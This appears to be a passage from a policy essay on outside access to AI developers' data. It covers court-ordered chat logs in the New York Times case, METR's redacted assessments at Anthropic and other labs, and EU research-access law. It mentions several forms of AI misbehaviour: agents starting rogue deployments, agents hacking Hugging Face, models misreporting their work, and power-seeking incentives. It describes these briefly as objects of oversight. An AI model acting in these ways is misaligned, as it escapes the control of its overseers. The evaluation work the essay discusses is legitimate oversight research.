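According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Wang relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI replied that removing names and contact details still leaves private medical details, confidential source code and trading strategies. It also cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users, after which Times reporters identified a woman from her supposedly anonymous searches. And it complained that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's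 models.

These were serious objections, and OpenAI's method would have exposed far fewer people. But it would also have let OpenAI run the searches for evidence against itself. A safety auditor has an even stronger reason to want a full sample, because a search finds only the kinds of failure someone thought to look for. The auditor could still have a small team read the raw text and give everyone else only counts and redacted examples.

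OpenAI says it complied with the order and that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. Bloomberg Law reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, this time from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of books and articles. Auditors should likewise ask for records from before a safeguard was added, since the safeguard may hide the problem in later records.

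The first 20 million conversations seem to have helped OpenAI, which had fought to keep most of them from the newspapers but can now cite them as evidence that copying is rare. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the newspapers' own experts put the rate of copying at 0.00011%, or about one in 900,000, for the Times and the Daily News group, and lower for the other plaintiffs. The longest word-for-word passages were 29 and 43 words.

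In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the newspapers' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's statements about its ability to search its data. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the newspapers also accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing its search tools for two years. If they are right about the tools, some of the 150 hours they spent searching may have been unnecessary. An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring a signed list of the developer's search tools before work begins.

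The main question in the case is whether training on the articles was "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the judge had not ruled on their motions as of November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### The lawyers' messages about deleted books

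OpenAI could claim privilege over its lawyers' messages about deleting the Library Genesis datasets. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion and all internal references to Library Genesis, and to let the authors question its in-house lawyers under oath, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*. In February 2026, Stein reversed her finding that OpenAI had waived the privilege.

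OpenAI's state of mind was one of the issues because it affects damages. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringed, but can reduce the award to $200 if the company proves it acted innocently. Wang thought that by denying willfulness, OpenAI was claiming to have acted in good faith, so the authors could see what its lawyers had told it. Stein disagreed because the authors have to prove willfulness, and a company can deny it without relying on legal advice. But OpenAI had to give up the defense that it believed its conduct was lawful, and it can't have employees testify to that belief without risking the privilege.

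Both judges also rejected the crime-fraud exception. Wang, who had read a sample of the messages in private, noted that any discussion of the deletion must have come after the alleged crime of downloading the books.

A developer sued over a dangerous model would face the same choice. If it tells the jury that it believed the release was legal, it may have to reveal its lawyers' advice. A favorable independent audit would let the developer show that it took care without disclosing its lawyers' files.

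### Which rules suit a safety audit

An evaluator's contract could adopt most of the inspection rules, including named reviewers, identity checks, entry logs and limits on copying, but not the penalty for breaking them. Anyone who willfully breaks the protective order risks punishment for contempt of court, whereas breaking a contract normally leads only to a lawsuit for damages.

The ban on experts with ties to competitors would be too strict for audits, because it would exclude evaluators who have tested a rival's models and who often have the most relevant experience. An audit contract should instead require evaluators to disclose such work and keep the teams separate. Evaluators should also disclose who pays them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026 after the company showed that their lawyers had funded it without saying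 so.

The order also has no exception for warning people in danger. An expert who discovered that a model could help someone make a weapon would need permission from the developer or the court before telling anyone outside the case. The order does not block subpoenas from other lawsuits and only requires the person who receives one to notify the developer and give it time to object.

Lawsuits are also too slow for testing a model before release. The newspapers first asked for conversation logs in May 2024, and Stein's ruling came 20 months later. The parties look only for evidence that bears on their claims, so nobody in the Times case had a reason to check whether ChatGPT could help with a cyberattack.

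What they find usually stays confidential unless someone files it in court, and the order doesn't presume that filed material should be secret. In September 2026, for example, the public learned that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT had called the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). But within 60 days of the end of the case, the parties must return or destroy most of the material they received, so later researchers can't check their conclusions against it.

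### Why a court can't undo a leak of weights

If someone discloses protected material by mistake, the order requires them to tell the company, use their "best efforts" to retrieve every copy and ask the recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement. These steps may work for a printout sent to the wrong law firm, but they would not work for model weights posted online. Strangers in many countries could copy the weights within hours, and a New York judge could not identify everyone who had a copy or make them delete it.

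A court could jail the person who leaked the weights and award the developer damages, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power could still run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer could not switch that copy off or repair it. A leaked memo can also do lasting damage, but a leaked model could be used to write malicious software. The people most at risk might have had nothing to do with the audit.

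Developers therefore need technical controls that make copying difficult. The inspection rooms already have some, but a large model won't run on an offline laptop, so auditors have to use the developer's servers, with secure hardware where it is available. One simple control is to limit how fast data can leave those servers. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection of one gigabit per second could send them out in a little over two hours, but at one megabit per second it would take about 93 days. That would give security staff time to notice a theft, while test scores and short transcripts would still get through easily.

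The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the developer also has to keep them off removable devices and require more than one person to approve any transfer. Technical controls also can't make an auditor forget how a training method works, so the developer still has to rely on the auditor's legal duty of confidentiality to protect that kind of secret.

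## METR's assessments inside AI companies in 2026

An evaluator that wants to examine a model before its release has to negotiate access with the developer, because there is no lawsuit in which a judge could order it. The developer can ask for control over what the evaluator publishes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published the main terms of several such deals. In early 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of one of Anthropic's reports. By October, Anthropic had announced terms without a veto. But in November, it used its contractual right to redact non-public information from METR's public report, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

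### Why METR's early work was not auditing

METR reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Some people took it for an auditor, so METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. OpenAI also did not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 or see the final version.

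An evaluator can promise confidentiality and still be an auditor, since financial auditors make the same promise. But financial auditors also give an opinion that investors can read. In 2023 METR had a duty of confidentiality but no right to publish.

METR is also funded differently from an accounting firm. It relies mainly on donations and has taken no money from AI companies, so no developer can pressure it by threatening its fees. It cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. A public company pays its auditor but is legally required to have one, whereas any AI developer can stop giving METR access.

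### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic asked METR to review its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. A small METR team received a draft that included the proposed redactions on February 11. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and it asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It sent its criticisms to Anthropic on February 25. Anthropic revised the report by March 3, and METR submitted an updated review the next day.

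METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving Anthropic's reason. Anthropic said it removed four to protect its intellectual property. METR thought this reason was fair, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic said it removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason.

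METR also asked whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak.

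These verdicts cover only text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it said in private messages, and some of those messages changed the review. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor and told readers why. METR dropped another criticism because Anthropic had privately explained why the model refused fewer safety-research tasks than earlier models. METR told readers that it found the explanation satisfactory but did not tell them what the explanation was.

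A report can therefore have no redactions and still rely on evidence that readers can't fully see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report from February 2026. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in it, but the report relied substantially on internal tests, signs of faster progress and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary. Judged only by the number of redactions, it would have seemed the more open of the two reports.

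The mutual nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say if it did. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, but it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have asked why if it never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

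### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried different terms in a pilot that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning text. Each also shared non-public information about the model's abilities and about how staff used and monitored AI.

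METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long. The executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

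No company had the right to approve the public report. Each received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. METR could therefore draw its own conclusions, but each company still decided which of its secrets METR could cite to support them.

METR also told readers less about redactions than it had in the Opus 4.6 review. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgment. The companies removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not tell readers about those redactions.

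A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The list of four participants therefore doesn't rule out a fifth that joined and withdrew. If six developers joined a similar exercise and the two with the worst results left before publication, readers of an accurate report on the other four would think the industry safer than it is.

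The option to exit can matter even if no company uses it, because an evaluator that wants to keep a company in the exercise has a reason to go easy on it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and made it slower to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

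METR stands by its conclusions, and it was right to drop a claim it couldn't defend, whatever its motive. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because an insurer or a large customer would want them when choosing between developers.

Some companies might have refused to join a first pilot that they could not leave quietly. A simple improvement would be to publish the list of participants on the first day, so that the public would know if a company later withdrew.

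### How METR keeps rivals' secrets apart

An evaluator that knows four competitors' secrets could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. METR described its precautions against this in February 2026. It assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a particular project may see. The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so nobody has to remember it.

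When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can generate or read its output. They work on a separate copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open.

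Staff also have to avoid revealing confidential information by accident. The name of a calendar event can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Even a truthful denial can reveal something. If an employee says that METR has no access to one company's new model but declines to answer about another's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the second. New employees practice handling such questions in mock interrogations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

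METR's policy allows staff to comment on developers only on the basis of public information and warns them against broad statements. If an employee says that no company has a model capable of some task, listeners may assume that the claim rests on inside knowledge. The people who know most about a developer are therefore among the least free to discuss it, which makes the terms of METR's formal reports more important.

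METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Lawyers have the same problem, as the hacking of the law firm Clark Hill showed, because a duty of confidentiality doesn't make people good at computer security.

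### Anthropic's October terms

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are to read this material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The company is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

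Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. It reports that METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

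Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, information about model architectures, and material covered by attorney-client privilege. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. That right lets an evaluator embarrass a company that redacts too much. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, METR had let many redactions pass without comment.

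Older agreements still governed work already under way. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewers state that Anthropic could still have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR's embedded team received, and they expected future work to have different terms.

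### Eleven weeks on research speed at Anthropic

In its most ambitious assessment of 2026, from August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

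METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It also learned when each model became available to most of the company's employees, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Outsiders can date a model only by its public launch, and some models never have one. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

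METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The published index alone is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Most of the METR team settled on about two after also considering evidence the public can't see, and they would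 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else added 0.2, so progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

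METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That permission is much broader than the narrow categories in Anthropic's October announcement, so the redactions in the assessment are not a fair test of the newer terms. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

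Both parts of that right are necessary. Suppose an evaluator bases a conclusion on four graphs, and the developer removes the most persuasive one. If the evaluator can't mention the redaction, readers will assume the other three graphs are all the evidence and may think the conclusion careless. If it can say only that something was removed, readers won't know whether it was a footnote or the main evidence. US courts address a similar problem by requiring a party that withholds privileged documents to describe them well enough for its opponent to challenge the claim of privilege.

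METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

| Assessment | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | What did it remove? |
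|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review, March | Yes | Sensitive information | METR reworded one minor point |
| Four-company pilot, February to March | No, but it could leave silently before approving its information | Any non-public information about itself | Some supporting details, often without notice to readers |
| Misalignment review, October | Yes | Any part of the review | Nothing |
| Research speed assessment, November | The redaction statement mentions no veto | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

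Anthropic, the company with the broadest powers, removed nothing in October. It removed a great deal in November, though METR mentions no veto. This is probably because the October reviewers were commenting on Anthropic's arguments, whereas the November report was about how Anthropic builds its models.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

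METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old rate, far less than anyone can measure with these methods. The true figure might have been on either side of two, yet Anthropic publicly stated without qualification that it had not crossed that line.

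Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed that threshold by then.

Testing the model alone could not have revealed this gap, because it was between two versions of a document. The evaluator needed the internal report and permission to discuss it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it presumably allowed the comparison to appear, which is to its credit. Even so, the public had only the August wording for more than two months. Under the broadest redaction right, a company could probably hide such a gap, and the evaluator could say only that something important was missing.

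### Taking METR's word for it

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details might speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but he gave the same reason for them and said the details had commercial value.

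This is a better reason than most companies have for keeping a trade secret. If Anthropic has found ways to use AI that double its rate of progress, publishing them could speed up the whole industry, which many people who worry about these models want to avoid. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

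The complaint is more serious because experts could disagree about what the hidden evidence means. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to weigh ambiguous evidence well, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have to trust METR to report it correctly.

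Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should not be in this position. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" what AI companies say about losing control of their models, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk and the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a good example of such a claim, because a researcher's own productivity can rise far more than the company's rate of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

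Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could read its evidence and form their own view. She gives three reasons for publishing. Companies would learn how their competitors handle safety problems, in enough detail to copy what works. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the debate over safety standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

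Her first reason conflicts with McCandlish's, because she wants competitors to learn from these reports and he fears that they will. Both can be right about different material. Every developer should copy a method for catching a model that misreports its work, but Anthropic wants to keep to itself a method for getting twice as many experiments out of a research team. An assessment of research speed consists largely of the second kind of material, so evidence transparency is hardest to achieve on the question where Cotra's employer most needed it.

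Cotra accepts that limited staff time and redactions of intellectual property will always leave gaps. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra has an interest in the matter, since METR would gain influence if outside investigations became normal. But publishing the evidence would also make METR's mistakes easier to find.

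Investors rarely see a financial auditor's workpapers either, and they mostly accept the opinion. But a regulator inspects the auditor's work, and nobody inspects METR's. A second evaluator could check it without revealing Anthropic's secrets by working from the same redacted evidence and publishing its own estimate before seeing METR's. Readers would have good reason to believe METR's figure if the second estimate was also about two, and if it was 1.3, they would know how much had depended on judgment.

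### Confidentiality by contract

All of METR's arrangements rest on contracts. METR attributes Anthropic's control over the Opus 4.6 review to their nondisclosure agreement, and Neal & Leroy negotiated the agreements for the four-company pilot. METR's codenames and confidentiality levels are its own internal rules. These contracts and rules can stop METR from disclosing information, but they would not defeat a subpoena.

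In the reported terms, privilege appears only in Anthropic's October categories, where it refers to Anthropic's communications with its own lawyers. Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to claim that what the company tells METR is privileged. Under this category, Anthropic can keep a lawyer's memo out of METR's report. But if METR has already read the memo, Anthropic has probably lost the attorney-client privilege, as MIT did, and redacting the report doesn't restore it.

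Employee-like access makes auditors more likely to see privileged material by accident, because someone with a company laptop can come across a legal memo while searching for something else. Anthropic would do better to block METR's accounts from its lawyers' files than to rely on redaction afterwards.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Сизов. Both arrangements put outsiders inside the company, but the law that lets banks show privileged papers to their supervisors doesn't extend to METR. A bank also can't choose its supervisor or dismiss the examiners.

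Anthropic could also argue that METR's researchers should be treated like employees for purposes of privilege. Some US courts do this for contractors who work as part of a company's staff, and METR's team similarly has desks, laptops and conversations with colleagues. But the contractors in those cases acted on the company's behalf. Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that METR's researchers were in effect working for Anthropic, and readers who believed that would have little reason to trust METR's reports.

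## Access for researchers at Anthropic and under EU platform law

Unlike an auditor, an academic researcher usually isn't asked whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so she can pick a narrow question and leave it open if the evidence is mixed. But she has to publish in enough detail for others to check her work, and she often has no contract with the developer. An auditor can sometimes do useful work under a promise of secrecy that would make a researcher's work pointless.

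In 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's risks and joined a pilot at the company in which outside researchers studied how people use Claude.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot. A Stanford language technology lab and an Oxford psychology lab each examined about 250,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot. METR examined about 250,000 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026.

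The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered each question for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights sorted similar answers into categories and dropped any category with too few users or conversations. The researchers received only category descriptions and the number of conversations in each, and never saw the conversations themselves.

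The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford team's early results link people's moods to Claude's behavior. For example, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, though this doesn't show which caused the other. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

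All three studies depend on Claude's judgment of its own conversations, and nobody could read the conversations to check it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges that if a question requires an answer, Claude will supply one even without evidence. For example, when asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their category, but that check covered only topics. Nobody had validated the tool's judgments of users' emotions, on which the Oxford study relies.

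The tool resembles the software sorting that OpenAI unsuccessfully proposed in the New York Times case. Sorting by the company's own software is reasonable when researchers want to know how people use a product, but much less suitable when they suspect the company of hiding something.

The method protects users well. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the results, and they identified nobody. Anthropic has also published the exact results the researchers received, so a litigant who subpoenaed the Stanford lab would learn little about Claude's users that wasn't already public. The researchers got no access to weights or activations, so the pilot doesn't show whether a similar arrangement could work for model internals.

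### What Anthropic could change

Anthropic's contracts let it review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Outside those grounds, the researchers could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for the company.

Before sharing the results, Anthropic altered or removed 1.9% of the categories for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and gave brief reasons. It says it shared most evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. But the Oxford figure leaves out one question. Anthropic removed all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't check it without the missing results.

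The researchers then had about 60 days to write up their findings, and Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of its tool. A company knows its own tool best, so it should be able to point out mistakes. But it is risky to let the company require changes for accuracy, because a company that dislikes a finding can almost always dispute the method. A safer contract would let the company comment on accuracy but leave the decision to the researcher. The company could require changes only to protect users, prevent misuse or keep specified secrets, and only within a fixed period.

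Someone also has to settle disagreements over what data to share. In the pilot, Anthropic's research team had the final say. Anthropic had also chosen three groups it already knew and trusted, so the pilot can't show how the company would treat a hostile researcher.

### A right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets "vetted researchers" demand non-public data from large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and does not require the companies' consent.

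The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base vets the researchers. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

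The regulator, not the platform, decides what confidentiality the researchers owe. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which allows the regulator to require a nondisclosure agreement or make the researchers work in a secure computing environment that logs their access. The platform may not add storage rules or limits on standard software that could hinder the research.

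| | Anthropic's pilot | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers? | Anthropic | The regulator |
| What can they study? | Their own questions, if the tool can answer them | Systemic risks in the EU, and what platforms do about them |
| What can they receive? | Categories and counts | Any data the regulator orders, possibly including individual users' histories |
| What can limit publication? | Anthropic's review on four grounds | Users' privacy rights, and any confidentiality terms the regulator sets |
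| Who settles a dispute over secrets? | Anthropic | The regulator, subject to the courts |

Once the regulator orders access, the platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the order. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. It considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access terms already reduce the risk enough.

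According to the European Commission, commercial concerns can justify changing how researchers access the data but do not automatically justify refusing access. US judges treat trade secrets in much the same way.

A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline, and the original decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson's guide to the Irish procedure, notes that a platform may have to appeal quickly if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data.

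The regulator has 80 working days to act on an application. The two 15-day periods, plus up to 65 working days to request, arrange and finish mediation, can bring the total to nearly eight months, not counting any court case. A developer might have replaced its model by then.

### The first year of applications

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened. They wanted to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in an earlier exercise on how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

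Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that they couldn't prove they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also given too little detail about security and what they would publish. They mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

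They also doubt that ordinary academic publishing suits the most sensitive data. Reviewers can't check a result if the researchers aren't allowed to share the data behind it. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had the same problem, so a legal right of access doesn't by itself make the findings easier to verify.

By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for platform data and none had obtained any, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. On September 16, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators still had not approved a single request for non-public data, according to notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*. She also said that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers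 while regularly selling it to customers.

Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, which is an easier request than access to non-public data. But after more than ten months, the new rules on non-public data had produced less usable research than Anthropic's voluntary pilot. Anthropic helped its three partners throughout, whereas Article 40 applicants need a regulator's approval and may then face objections from the company. The European system may improve as regulators publish guidance, but an AI access law would need to fund both the regulator and the applicants' legal and security work.

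### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and its extra duties begin by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, so Claude was not yet covered.

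The classification is based on ChatGPT's web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. It isn't clear whether Article 40 covers the many conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it doesn't count as one, they think the assessment should consider how the model's design and training affect the information people receive.

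AI features inside other search engines can also fall under the law. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, filed one of the first requests, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read Google's AI summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the group was already using its access, which conflicts with Weller's statement twelve days later that regulators had approved nobody.

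It is unclear whether a researcher could use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT's weights. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data", and platforms prefer to read the word as meaning ready-made, anonymous statistics. The Commission's broader examples include users' histories, tests of new features and records of changes to moderation systems, but not model weights.

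A researcher would have to show that studying a systemic risk required access to the weights, and OpenAI would object that a leak could be irreversible. The regulator could address this by ordering the analysis to run on OpenAI's servers. Requests for conversation records and internal test results are more realistic, and this data would also be more useful for many questions about elections or users' mental health. None of this helps before a release, because the rules apply only to services that already have millions of users.

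### Protecting researchers from the company

Many researchers test AI models through ordinary accounts, with no special access. They try to make the model misbehave, which often breaks the company's terms of service, and the company can then close their accounts or sue them. Neither privilege, which protects a company's evidence from a court, nor confidentiality, which protects its secrets from outsiders, addresses this problem. These researchers may know none of the company's secrets, and they need protection from the company.

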